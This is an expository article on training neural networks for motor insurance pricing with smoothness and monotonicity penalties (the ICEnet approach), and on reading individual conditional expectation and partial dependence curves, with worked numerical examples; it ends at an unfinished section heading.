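# Smoothness penalties on neural network predictions, and individual conditional expectation curves as a check on what a model has learned

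## Why a neural network's predictions can be rough, and why that matters

A neural network fitted to tabular data makes a prediction for each row of a table from the entries in that row. In motor insurance, a row describes a policy, with entries such as the driver's age, the car's age and power, and the region. The network predicts the expected number of claims on that policy in a year, which helps determine the price. Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, are interested in these networks because they often predict claims more accurately than older models. But ordinary training does nothing to make the predictions change gradually as one entry changes. A customer whose other circumstances stay the same might pay €400 at age 41, €412 at 42, €404 at 43 and €416 at 44.

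Those prices are invented, but Richman and Wüthrich (2024) set out to remove the same zigzag pattern in *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*. Their network, the ICEnet, is trained with a penalty on rough predictions.

### Claims, exposure and the linear model

Each input column is a covariate, and $x$ denotes all the covariates of a policy. The fitted prediction function $f(x)$ predicts the policy's claim frequency, meaning claims per year of cover. Policies run for different lengths of time, so actuaries also record each policy's exposure $v$, the fraction of a year the policy ran, and predict $v \cdot f(x)$ claims. A car insured from July to December has an exposure of 0.5.

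Averages must also account for exposure. Suppose one driver completes a full year without a claim, while another wrecks the car after a tenth of a year and cancels. Their frequencies are 0 and 10 claims a year. The plain average of 5 is far too high, because together they made one claim in 1.1 years of cover, or 0.91 a year. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) notes that a policy-by-policy average can misprice the portfolio when exposure and loss per year depend on each other. Cancellation after an accident creates such a dependence. This is why actuaries weight their loss functions by exposure.

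Much of the research uses one public data set of French motor liability policies. In the preprint of the ICEnet paper, Richman and Wüthrich (2023) fitted their models to 610,206 of its records, which had 23,737 claims over 322,392 years of exposure, or 0.0736 claims per year of exposure. Claims are rare enough that policies without one account for 95 percent of the exposure, based on the counts in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025). One of the covariates is the bonus-malus score, which is based on past claims. It runs from 50 to 230 with an entry level of 100, according to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026). A score below 100 earns a discount (bonus), and a score above 100 brings a surcharge (malus).

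Training needs a number for how badly a set of predictions fits the data. For claim counts the usual choice is the Poisson deviance. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of 0, 1, 2 or more claims when the expected number is $\mu$. The deviance is twice the gap between the log-likelihood of a perfect model, which predicts every count exactly, and the log-likelihood of the model at hand. For policies with counts $y_i$ and predictions $\mu_i = v_i f(x_i)$, that works out as

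$$D = 2\sum_i \left[\mu_i - y_i + y_i \log\frac{y_i}{\mu_i}\right],$$

where the logarithmic term is zero for a policy without claims. Lower is better. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025), in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, give a small example with four observations, two without a claim and two with one. Predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a deviance of 1.47, and predicting the average of 0.5 for everyone has a deviance of 2.77. Papers usually report the mean per policy.

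The standard pricing model is the generalised linear model, or GLM, which the Casualty Actuarial Society (2016), a professional body for actuaries, describes as widely used in personal insurance. A GLM multiplies each covariate by a coefficient and adds up the results. A link function, here the logarithm, connects that sum to the predicted mean:

$$\log f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p.$$

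Exponentiating the sum turns it into a product, so each covariate multiplies the frequency by its own factor, which actuaries call a relativity. To capture a nonlinear effect, the actuary adds columns, such as one that is 1 for drivers aged 30 and over and 0 for everyone else.

A GLM's coefficients are easy to read and change. In a GLM of aircraft accidents, Chalk and colleagues include the number of aircraft registered to the same owner. The relativity is 1 for an owner with one aircraft, about 1.11 for ten and about 0.94 for sixteen. The fall comes almost entirely from one coefficient, −0.158, on the column for "sixteen or more". An actuary who doubts the fall can shrink or delete that coefficient and know exactly how the predictions will change, because the model has no interactions, so the factor for a given number of aircraft is the same whatever the aircraft's other characteristics.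 Chalk and colleagues say they "would certainly challenge and likely adjust" relativities like these before using them to set prices.

### Where the roughness comes from

A feedforward network also ends in a weighted sum and a link function, but the columns in that sum come from training rather than from the actuary. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the covariates, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which maps an input $z$ to $\max(0, z)$. Units in each later layer do the same with the outputs of the layer before.

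Actuaries already know a function similar to the ReLU. The hinge function $\max(0, \text{age} - 28)$ is flat up to age 28 and rises in a straight line after it, and a sum of hinges is a line that bends at each one. In another version of the aircraft model, Chalk and colleagues get a reasonable curve from only two hinges, at ages 4 and 28. The logarithm of the accident frequency falls by 0.160 a year until age 4, by 0.059 a year between ages 4 and 28, and by 0.025 a year after that.

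The zigzag premium is just as cheap to build. Three ReLU units are enough:

$$0.03\max(0, \text{age}-41) - 0.05\max(0, \text{age}-42) + 0.05\max(0, \text{age}-43).$$

At ages 41 to 44 this sum equals 0, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04. Taking exponentials and multiplying by €400, with the average cost of a claim held constant, gives €400, €412, €404 and €416. Training can easily produce uneven predictions like these. The deviance is a sum with one term per policy, and no term compares the prediction at 43 with those at 42 and 44. If the 43-year-olds in the data happened to have few accidents, a dip at 43 lowers the deviance.

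One could fix this toy formula by hand because each unit depends only on age, but units in a real network mix covariates. Suppose the middle unit were $\max(0, \text{age} + 0.1 \times \text{score} - 52)$, where score is the driver's bonus-malus score. The line would still bend at age 42 for a driver with a score of 100, but at age 47 for a driver with a score of 50. Weakening the unit to fix the first driver's price would also change the second driver's price from age 47 onwards, which may not have needed fixing.

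Real networks are much more complicated. The one in the 2023 preprint has layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and roughly 1,500 weights and constants, and driver age enters through all 32 units of the first layer. No single weight or constant represents the effect of age, so an actuary can't adjust that effect by editing one number, as they could with a GLM coefficient.

Mixing also means that a covariate can have a different effect for each record. Chalk and colleagues show this with a gradient boosting machine, a sum of many small decision trees, which has no such coefficients either. In their GLM, going from one registered aircraft to ten multiplied every predicted frequency by 1.107. In the boosted model, the same change multiplied one record's prediction by 1.17 and another's by 1.73, a difference that a single average curve would hide.

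### What smooth and monotone mean

A grid is an ordered list of values for one covariate, such as ages 18, 19, 20 and so on. With the other covariates held fixed, the model's predictions along the grid are $f_1, \dots, f_K$. These predictions are monotone increasing if $f_{u+1} \geq f_u$ at every step, and monotone decreasing if $f_{u+1} \leq f_u$ at every step.

Measures of smoothness differ, but they share the idea that a curve is smoother when the step in the prediction from one grid value to the next changes less. The zigzag premium has steps of +€12, −€8 and +€12, so the step changes by €20 each time. A premium that rises by €5 every year has constant steps. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, penalise changes in the step, while the ICEnet penalty applies to the differences between successive changes. Both penalties depend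 on the size of the bends on the grid, so a ReLU network, which is full of corners, can still count as smooth if the corners are slight.

Smoothness and monotonicity don't imply each other. A price that stays flat from age 17 to 20, drops sharply at 21 and stays flat until 30 is monotone but not smooth. A price can also be smooth without being monotone, for example if it falls gradually through the thirties and rises gradually in old age.

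### Why insurers want both

One reason to smooth predictions is that observed claim frequencies are noisy where exposure is small. At the French frequency of 0.0736 claims per year of exposure, a group of drivers with 10,000 years of exposure should produce about 736 claims, and chance moves the observed frequency by about 0.003 in either direction (one standard deviation). A group with 100 years of exposure should produce about seven claims, and chance moves its frequency by 0.027, more than a third of the expected value. Richman and Wüthrich plotted the raw French frequencies against each covariate and found them erratic, especially where exposure was small. The true risk of a 43-year-old is presumably close to that of a 42-year-old, but the chance errors at the two ages are independent. A dip at a single age with little exposure is therefore probably noise, and smoothing reduces it by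 using data from the ages on either side.

The second sign of noise in the preprint comes from repeated training. Richman and Wüthrich trained the same network ten times on the same data, using only the deviance as the loss and changing only the random elements of training. The average curves for driver age and vehicle power differed in shape from run to run, so they can't all be right.

A monotonicity requirement uses knowledge from outside the data. Other things being equal, a worse bonus-malus score should mean more claims, and a larger sum insured should mean a higher average cost per claim. A network that predicts fewer claims for a worse score has most likely learned a chance pattern in the sample.

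Insurers also have to explain their prices. Richman and Wüthrich point out that a rate which rises one year and falls the next is hard to justify to a customer, and that answering complaints costs money. They expect smoothness to matter most for driver age, vehicle age and the bonus-malus score, because these are likely to change at each renewal. Chalk and colleagues describe successive renewals as a "customer journey" and give the example of an insurer that wants the price to fall smoothly between ages 17 and 30. Laub and colleagues go further and include smoothness and monotonicity among six requirements for an acceptable pricing model, along with a visible effect for each covariate.

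Regulators are also interested in explanations. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2021) asks reviewers of pricing models to look at the disruption to individual policyholders' premiums and at how the insurer can explain it to policyholders. This guidance sets no standard for smoothness, but a premium that zigzags with age would be awkward to explain in such a review.

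Where the data are plentiful and the risk really does jump, the statistical argument for smoothing no longer applies, and only the commercial one remains. Chalk and colleagues recommend step functions for a covariate where the actuary expects a sudden change. A jump is plausible at 100, the entry level of the French bonus-malus score, because policyholders at exactly 100 include people who have just joined the scheme. They may differ from those at 99 or 101 for reasons that have little to do with one point of score. A model that smooths over a real jump will overcharge on one side of it and undercharge on the other, and its deviance will be higher.

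Even small losses of fit matter, because the gains from using a network are already small. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) compared GLMs with hybrids that add a network's corrections to a GLM. On each of six held-out parts of the French data, the better hybrid lowered the deviance by about 0.002, or around 1 percent (from 0.2762 to 0.2743 in one of them). On Norwegian data, the hybrid gained almost nothing. A smoothing method that raised the deviance by 0.002 on the French data would remove the hybrid's advantage over a GLM.

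A smoothness penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the roughness of the predictions along a covariate. Its weight, λ, controls the trade-off between smoothness and fit. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the model's prediction for one case as one covariate varies and all the others stay fixed. The ICEnet applies the smoothness penalty to the same ICE curves that an actuary would later inspect. This raises the questions of what is lost by smoothing the predictions and whether a smooth curve shows what it seems to show about the model.

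## How individual conditional expectation curves are drawn and read

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) introduced ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. The method uses only the model's predictions, so it works for neural networks, boosted trees and GLMs.

### Drawing the curves

To draw ICE curves for driver age, an analyst first fixes a grid of ages $a_1, \dots, a_K$. Goldstein and colleagues used every value that occurs in the data, but evenly spaced values and quantiles are also common. The analyst then copies the first policy's row $K$ times and writes a different grid age into each copy, leaving the region, the car and the bonus-malus score alone. These altered copies are pseudo-data. The fitted model makes a prediction for each copy, and a line through the $K$ predictions is that policy's ICE curve. Repeating this for the other policies fills in the plot. In symbols,

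$$\text{ICE}_i(a_u) = f(a_u,\, x_{i,-j}), \qquad u = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $j$ is the covariate that varies and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all the other covariates of case $i$, at their observed values. A single curve of this kind also goes by the name "ceteris paribus curve", for example in *midr* (2025), which describes a software package for interpreting models.

Drawing ICE curves does not require retraining the model, but it does require one prediction for each case at each grid value. For the 610,206 French policies and a grid containing each age from 18 to 90, that would be about 44.5 million predictions. Most ICE plots therefore show only a sample of the cases.

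Goldstein and colleagues also put a dot on each curve at the case's actual covariate value. The curve describes a row in the data only at that dot. Elsewhere it may pass through combinations of values that no real case has, a weakness that a later section covers.

### The average curve and what it hides

Before ICE curves, the usual picture of a covariate's effect was the partial dependence curve, which Friedman (2001) proposed in *Greedy Function Approximation*. It plots the average prediction when every case has the same value of the covariate:

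$$\text{PD}(a_u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(a_u,\, x_{i,-j}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ICE}_i(a_u).$$

The second equality holds by definition, so an ICE plot contains all the information in a partial dependence plot, which averages the ICE curves. Friedman knew that averaging could be a problem, and he recommended the average curve where the covariate's effect does not depend too strongly on the other covariates. As a check, he suggested comparing the average with the curves for a few randomly chosen cases, which is essentially an ICE plot, more than a decade before the name was introduced.

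The averaging matters a great deal when the question is smoothness. Suppose a portfolio has two kinds of driver in equal numbers, and the model's prices for them zigzag in opposite directions:

| Age | Driver A | Driver B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | €400 | €400 | €400 |
| 42 | €412 | €392 | €402 |
| 43 | €404 | €404 | €404 |
| 44 | €416 | €396 | €406 |

The partial dependence curve is a straight line that rises by €2 a year, but neither driver's prices follow it. An actuary who looked only at this average would pass the model as smooth and miss the pricing problems for both kinds of driver.

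Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the same loss of information with an effect that is large and simple. They simulated 1,000 cases from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \geq 0] + \text{noise},$$

where each covariate is uniform between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the bracketed term is 1 when $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. For a case with negative $X_3$, the slope of $Y$ in $X_2$ is −5. For any other case it is −5 + 10 = +5. Take two cases with $X_1 = 0$, one of each kind. As $X_2$ goes from −0.8 to 0.8, the expected value of $Y$ falls from 4 to −4 for the first case and rises from −4 to 4 for the second. Their average is 0 at both ends and everywhere in between.

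About half the cases fall on each side of zero, so the average slope over the sample is close to ½ × (−5) + ½ × 5 = 0. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a gradient boosting model to these data, and its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, even though the terms containing $X_2$ account for about 89 percent of the variance of $Y$. The ICE plot of the same model has two bundles of roughly straight lines, one going up and one going down.

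The flat line also depends on which cases are in the sample. If 80 percent of the cases had positive $X_3$, the average slope would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, although the effect on each case would be unchanged. A partial dependence curve can therefore change from one year to the next because an insurer's mix of customers has changed, even if the model has not.

### Centred and derivative plots

ICE curves often start at very different heights. A driver with a bad claims record has a high predicted frequency at every age and a driver with a clean one has a low frequency, and on a plot of hundreds of such curves the differences in height can swamp the differences in shape. A centred ICE plot removes the heights by subtracting each curve's own value at a reference point $a^*$:

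$$\text{ICE}_i(a_u) - \text{ICE}_i(a^*).$$

Goldstein and colleagues found the plots easiest to read when the reference is the lowest or highest observed value. If it is the lowest, all curves start at zero, and each curve's height at the right-hand edge is the cumulative effect of moving the covariate across its whole range. In the simulated example, the centred curves would all start at zero where $X_2 = -1$ and end near +10 or −10.

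One example uses the Boston housing data and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts the median house price of a census tract. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was mostly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. Centring the individual curves showed that age raised the prediction for some tracts and lowered it for others, with differences of up to about 14 percent of the observed range of prices. Colouring the curves by a second covariate, the number of rooms, suggested a reason, since predictions tended to rise with age in tracts where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall with age in the rest.

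A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve on the vertical axis, usually with the standard deviation of the slopes in a panel below. Where the slopes are equal, the covariate has the same effect on every case. In the housing example, the slopes were near zero up to an age of about 60, after which some were positive and others negative. In the simulated example, the slopes for $X_3$ differed only between −0.025 and 0.025. This is correct, because the expected $Y$ jumps by $10X_2$ as $X_3$ crosses zero, up or down depending on the sign of $X_2$.

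Derivative plots can miss zigzags in ICE curves. The software of Goldstein and colleagues smooths each curve before estimating its slope, because raw slopes are noisy, and this smoothing can remove the roughness an actuary is looking for. To check a pricing model for zigzags, it's safer to compute the change in prediction between neighbouring points on the unsmoothed curve.

### What the shapes mean

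If a model is additive in the covariate, meaning that its predictions have the form $g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, its curves are all parallel. The gap between the curves of cases $i$ and $k$ is $h(x_{i,-j}) - h(x_{k,-j})$, which doesn't depend on $x_j$, the covariate on the horizontal axis. Conversely, if all the curves in a plot are parallel, the model is additive in the covariate for the cases and grid values plotted, because each curve equals the first curve plus a constant for that case.

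Goldstein and colleagues checked this on data from $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 + \text{noise}$. They fitted a model that could include an interaction between the two covariates, though the data contained none. The ICE curves for $X_1$ were a stack of similar parabolas, so the model had learned little interaction. The partial dependence curve alone could not have shown this, since many different sets of individual curves average to a parabola.

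Curves that fan out or cross are not parallel, so they indicate an interaction, meaning that the covariate's effect depends on the values of other covariates. The effect differs in size when curves fan out, and if they cross, the model also reverses the order of two cases. For example, one driver might be a better risk than another at age 25 but a worse one at 60. If all the curves coincide, the other covariates make no difference to the predictions.

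These rules apply to whatever quantity is on the vertical axis, which complicates their use for insurance models. A GLM with a logarithmic link and no interaction terms is additive in the logarithm of the frequency and multiplicative in the frequency itself. In the previous section's GLM of aircraft accidents, going from one registered aircraft to ten multiplied every predicted frequency by 1.107. A record that starts at 0.05 accidents a year would rise by 0.005, and one that starts at 0.20 by 0.021. On a plot of frequencies the two curves spread apart, although the model has no interactions in the actuary's sense. On a plot of logarithms both rise by 0.102 and stay parallel. The boosted model's factors for the same change, 1.17 for one record and 1.73 for another, are rises of 0.157 and 0.548 in the logarithm. These rises differ on the logarithmic scale too, so the boosted model has a real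 interaction.

Friedman points out that when a covariate enters a model additively or multiplicatively, the partial dependence curve completely describes its effect. An actuary can check the multiplicative case by eye by plotting log frequencies, or by dividing each curve by its starting value instead of subtracting that value.

### An interaction in a network's wine ratings

The neural network in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* predicts the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements. The data cover about 5,000 Portuguese wines, and each wine's quality is the median score that three tasters gave it blind, on a scale from 1 to 10. The network has 3 hidden units and explains about 37 percent of the variance in the training scores.

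On average, the predicted score rises with pH in a straight line. Colouring the centred ICE curves by alcohol content shows that this relationship differs between high- and low-alcohol wines. For high-alcohol wines, the prediction rises with pH, as the average suggests. For many low-alcohol wines, it falls at first and rises only at high pH, where the data contain no such wines, and the total effect is negative. Between the lowest and the highest pH, predictions for the wines differ by roughly 40 percent of the range of the response. A winemaker who relied on the average curve for a low-alcohol wine would get the direction of the effect wrong.

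That is, the winemaker would get the *network's* prediction wrong. It is much less certain that tasters respond to pH this way. The network leaves most of the variance unexplained, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that such plots are highly sensitive to the number of hidden units and to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The review *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that interactions on an ICE plot can also come from noise or overfitting.

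### Testing whether the data contain the interaction

A flexible model will produce curves that are not quite parallel even if the data contain no interaction, because it also fits some of the noise. The useful comparison is therefore with curves from the same kind of model fitted to data without the interaction. Goldstein and colleagues make that comparison with a lineup test, which they took from earlier work on statistical graphics. The test is named after the police lineup because a viewer has to pick the real plot from among decoys, called null plots.

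To make the null plots, they first fit an additive model $g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$ to the real data, estimating the two functions in alternation. They then shuffle the model's residuals, or errors, and add them back to its fitted values to get new responses. These are as noisy as the real responses but by construction contain no interaction between covariate $j$ and the rest. Finally, they train the original type of model on the new responses and draw its ICE plot. Any crossing or fanning in that plot comes from the noise and the learning algorithm.

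Doing this 19 times gives 19 null plots, and the real plot goes among them at a random position. If the data contained no interaction, the real plot would be one of 20 plots of the same kind, and a viewer would pick it with probability 1/20. A correct pick is therefore significant at the 0.05 level. The viewer only has to find the plot that differs from the others, and does not need to know what an interaction looks like.

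Their first lineup used data from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. The trial included 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, with 37 covariates and a symptom score after 15 weeks. The model was a sum of Bayesian regression trees, and the horizontal axis showed the treatment. The partial dependence line was flat, suggesting that the two treatments were equally good. But the individual lines crossed, with predicted differences between the treatments from −3 to +3 points, a span of almost 20 percent of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones. The real plot stood out clearly in the lineup, and Goldstein and colleagues rejected additivity at the 0.05 level.

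The wine network did much worse. Its real plot and one null plot both stood out in the lineup for their unusually wide spread and strong curvature, so a network of this type can produce a similar-looking pH interaction from data that have none. A viewer who happened to choose the real plot would have a valid result at the 0.05 level, but Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence modest.

Both verdicts rest on the authors' own description of the plots, which they printed for readers to try, and not on a count of independent viewers. Other lineup studies have used such counts. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 73 people recruited online looked at one lineup and 11 chose the real plot, compared with about four expected from guessing among 20 plots (p = 0.0171). According to *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014), more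 viewers make the test more powerful, and nobody would use a lineup in practice where a classical test is available.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) replaces the lineup's viewer with a number that measures how far the ICE curves are from parallel. Its procedure, PINT, shuffles the responses among the cases, retrains the model and recomputes the number, usually many times. An interaction counts as detected if the number for the real model exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones. Herbinger and colleagues tried PINT on simulated data in which $X_1$ interacted with $X_2$, and $X_3$ was nearly a copy of $X_2$ but had no interaction of its own. In 30 repetitions at each of two sample sizes, PINT never flagged $X_3$ and flagged $X_1$ and $X_2$ almost every time. Its null data are cruder than the lineup's because shuffling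 the responses destroys every effect in the data, including the additive ones that Goldstein and colleagues take care to keep. Herbinger and colleagues describe PINT as a detection procedure, not a formal test.

An ICE plot can support claims about the model and claims about the world, but they need different evidence. The plot itself shows that the wine network treats weak and strong wines differently, because the curves are the network's predictions. Claims of this kind matter to an insurer, since customers pay what the fitted model predicts whether or not it is right about the risk. Showing that weak and strong wines really differ requires a test like the lineup. Similarly, a dip in a price curve at age 43 proves that the model's price is lower for 43-year-olds, but it isn't evidence that they have fewer accidents. Goldstein and colleagues built their test only for interactions and left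 other hypotheses to future work. A lineup for roughness would need null data in which the effect of age is smooth.

Drawing more ICE curves from the same model does not help with claims about the world. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) measured the sources of variance in partial dependence curves, which are averages of ICE curves, on simulated data where they knew the true effect. They trained well-tuned boosted trees on 30 separate samples of 1,250 cases. For a covariate with an interaction, the variance of the partial dependence curve was 0.0217, of which 0.0209 came from differences between the trained models and almost none from the finite number of ICE curves in each average. The average curves of the French claims network in the previous section also changed shape between training runs. Heiß and colleagues reduced the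 variance by averaging the curves of five models, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data.

### Tools for plots with too many curves

A plot with a thousand crossing lines is hard to read. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem and illustrates it with a simulated effect that is a parabola for every case, opening upwards for some and downwards for others. The ICE plot clearly shows that the flat average is wrong, but the tangled lines don't show which covariate determines the direction.

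An early remedy was to group the curves. *VINE* (2019) clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, then fits a decision tree with a single split to find a rule that describes each cluster, such as "weight above 3". It merges clusters whose rules are nearly the same. Its weakness is that it forms the clusters without considering whether a simple rule can describe them. In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) tested the method on simulated data with a known interaction. It separated the curves correctly with two clusters, but with five it produced groups that still mixed curves of different shapes. An analyst with real data wouldn't know which number to choose.

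REPID, a method from Herbinger and colleagues, searches for the rule directly. It subtracts each ICE curve's mean, which leaves only the shape, and measures how far the shapes lie from their average. For each possible split of the cases by another covariate, it computes how much closer the curves would be to the average of their own group, and it keeps the split that brings them closest. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this distance depends only on interactions with the covariate of interest. Their later method, GADGET, does the same for several covariates at once. On an example close to the one with $X_2$ and $X_3$ above, with a neural network as the model, GADGET made one split, at −0.003, where the true boundary was 0. This split removed about 98 percent of the differences between the curves.

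The distance is also useful as a number in its own right, under the name heterogeneity. At grid value $a_u$ the calculation is

$$H(a_u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{ICE}^c_i(a_u) - \text{PD}^c(a_u)\right]^2,$$

where the superscript $c$ marks curves with their own mean subtracted. Averaging $H$ over the grid and taking the square root gives a value in the units of the prediction. For $X_2$ in the simulated example, the centred curves are $+5X_2$ and $-5X_2$ and their average is zero, so $H = 25X_2^2$. Its mean over the range from −1 to 1 is 25/3, and the square root is 2.89. After a split at $X_3 = 0$, the heterogeneity in each half is zero.

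Different summaries of the same ICE curves can lead to different conclusions. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) computes the standard deviation along each curve, then the mean and spread of those values across cases. For $X_2$, every curve has a standard deviation of 2.89, so the mean is also 2.89. The method would therefore correctly rank $X_2$ as important, whereas partial dependence gives it an importance of zero. But the spread across cases is zero, because slopes of −5 and +5 produce the same standard deviation. An analyst who took that zero to mean "no interaction" would miss that the effect of $X_2$ reverses between cases.

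*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that combines these ideas. Its example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 11 covariates. The hour of the day had by far the largest heterogeneity, at 96 rentals, compared with an importance (the spread of the average curve) of 122. The first split separated working days, which had two commuting peaks, from days off, which had a single broad peak. Further splits by temperature and year reduced the heterogeneity to 55. The package also calculates how much of the variance of the network's predictions the curves account for, which was 70.3 percent with one average curve per covariate and 90.2 percent with the regional curves.

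*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the ICE curves of a black-box model only to find the regions. It then fits one new curve per region to the data and predicts with those curves instead of the black-box model. On 24 real data sets, the new model was never less accurate than the ordinary additive model it was compared with.

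These measures all compare curves with one another, so they don't measure whether an individual curve is smooth. If every customer in a portfolio had driver A's zigzag prices, the ICE curves would be identical and the heterogeneity would be zero. Detecting the zigzag requires comparing neighbouring points on the same curve, as Richman and Wüthrich do in the ICEnet's training loss.

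## How a smoothness penalty is added to a network's training

At every training step, Richman and Wüthrich compute ICE curves for a batch of policies, measure how rough the curves are and add the result to the loss. The network's architecture does not change, so for the French data they use the ReLU network from the first section.

### The training procedure

Before training starts, the analyst chooses which covariates should have a smooth effect, a monotone effect, or both. On the French data, Richman and Wüthrich smoothed all five ordered covariates: driver age, vehicle age, vehicle power, bonus-malus score and population density. They also required the predicted frequency to rise with the last three. They applied neither constraint to region and vehicle brand, whose values have no order and so no neighbours to compare.

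Each listed covariate needs a grid. For density, Richman and Wüthrich used the 100 percentiles. For the others they used every value in the data: 111 bonus-malus scores, 83 driver ages, 77 vehicle ages and 12 levels of vehicle power. That makes 383 grid values in all. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of policies (1,024 in this case) and predict each policy's claims from its real row.
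2. Make each row's pseudo-data for every listed covariate, and run the same network, with the same weights, on all the copies.
3. Compute the penalties from the resulting ICE curves.
4. Add the penalties to the deviance of the real predictions.
5. Work out how the total changes with each weight in the network (the gradient), and move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

One batch requires 1,024 × 384 = 393,216 predictions, and the whole training set has about 233.7 million rows of pseudo-data. These rows have no claims data, because nobody knows how many accidents a 43-year-old driver would have had at 60. The deviance therefore uses only the real rows, and the pseudo-data affect training only through the penalties.

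The method works because the real rows and the pseudo-data go through the same network. A change in the weights that straightens a policy's ICE curve also changes the prediction that sets its price, since the curve passes through that prediction at the policy's actual covariate value. After training, the analyst discards the pseudo-data. Pricing a policy then takes a single prediction, as it does with a network trained without the penalty.

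### The two penalties

Let $f_1, \dots, f_K$ be one policy's ICE curve for one covariate. The first difference is the step between neighbours, $\Delta f_u = f_u - f_{u-1}$. Differencing the steps gives the second difference, and differencing once more gives the third:

$$\Delta^3 f_u = f_u - 3f_{u-1} + 3f_{u-2} - f_{u-3}.$$

The smoothness penalty adds up the squares of these third differences and multiplies the sum by a penalty weight:

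$$\lambda^{s} \sum_{u=4}^{K} \left(\Delta^3 f_u\right)^2.$$

The sum starts at the fourth grid value because a third difference needs four predictions. Richman and Wüthrich took this measure from Whittaker–Henderson smoothing, a method from the 1920s that actuaries have often used on mortality tables. Squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling, and it penalizes one large kink more than several small ones.

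The monotonicity penalty adds up only the steps in the forbidden direction:

$$\lambda^{m} \sum_{u=2}^{K} \max\left(\delta\, \Delta f_u,\, 0\right),$$

where $\delta$ is −1 if the curve should rise and +1 if it should fall. A step in the permitted direction costs nothing, however large it is. The loss for one policy is its deviance plus a smoothness penalty for each covariate on the first list and a monotonicity penalty for each covariate on the second. Every penalty has its own weight, so the French model has eight weights to set.

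Both penalties apply to the predicted frequency and ignore exposure, so a one-month policy counts as much in the smoothing as a one-year policy. The deviance of a claim-free policy, by contrast, is proportional to its exposure. The differences also ignore the distance between grid values. The bonus-malus grid has 111 values in a range from 50 to 230, so it must have gaps. If part of a grid were 50, 51, 52, 60, a linear effect of 0.001 per point would have a third difference of 0.007 instead of zero.

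The published code differs slightly from the second formula because it squares each forbidden step before adding. Squaring makes the pressure on a forbidden step fade as the step shrinks, rather than stay constant until the step disappears, so training tends to leave small violations in place. The printed listings are also inconsistent, because the model passes the penalty layer several settings that the layer doesn't define. We therefore can't tell from the listings which form produced the published results, and anyone reusing the published weights would need to check which form they are using.

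### A worked example

Suppose a network predicts these frequencies for one policy at five neighbouring ages:

| Grid value | Prediction | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | | | |
| 2 | 0.09 | −0.01 | | |
| 3 | 0.11 | +0.02 | +0.03 | |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.09 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.09 |

The squares of the third differences are 0.0064 and 0.0081, which sum to 0.0145. The sequence 0.100, 0.095, 0.092, 0.090, 0.089 covers much the same range but is smoother. Its first differences are −0.005, −0.003, −0.002 and −0.001, and its third differences are −0.001 and 0. The squares of these third differences sum to 0.000001, which is 14,500 times smaller.

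Richman and Wüthrich used a smoothness weight of 10 for driver age. At that weight, the penalty is 0.145 for the rough sequence and 0.00001 for the smooth one. The mean deviance per policy on the French data is about 0.24, so the penalty would add 60 percent to the loss if every policy had the rough curve, and almost nothing if every policy had the smooth one.

Because of the squaring, the penalty grows with the square of the zigzag's size. The same pattern at a tenth of the size (0.100, 0.099, 0.101, 0.098, 0.099) has a hundredth of the penalty, or 0.00145 at λ = 10. If a high-risk driver had the rough pattern at three times the height, from 0.30 down to 0.24 and back up to 0.27, the penalty would be nine times as large, although the percentage changes in the price would be the same. The ICEnet therefore smooths the curves of high-risk drivers more strongly than those of low-risk drivers.

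The monotonicity penalty adds up the steps that go against the required direction. If the frequency should fall with age, these are the two rises in the rough sequence, which total 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. If it should rise, they are the two falls, which total 0.04. Richman and Wüthrich set the weight λ to 100 for each of their monotone covariates, so the weighted penalties are 3 and 4, both more than ten times the deviance. The code squares the steps, which gives sums of 0.0005 and 0.0010 and weighted penalties of only 0.05 and 0.10. The same λ therefore produces a much smaller penalty when the steps are squared.

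The smooth sequence falls at every step, so its monotonicity penalty is zero if the frequency should fall. If the frequency should rise, the penalty is 0.011, or 1.1 after weighting, even though the curve is almost perfectly smooth.

### Choosing the penalty weight

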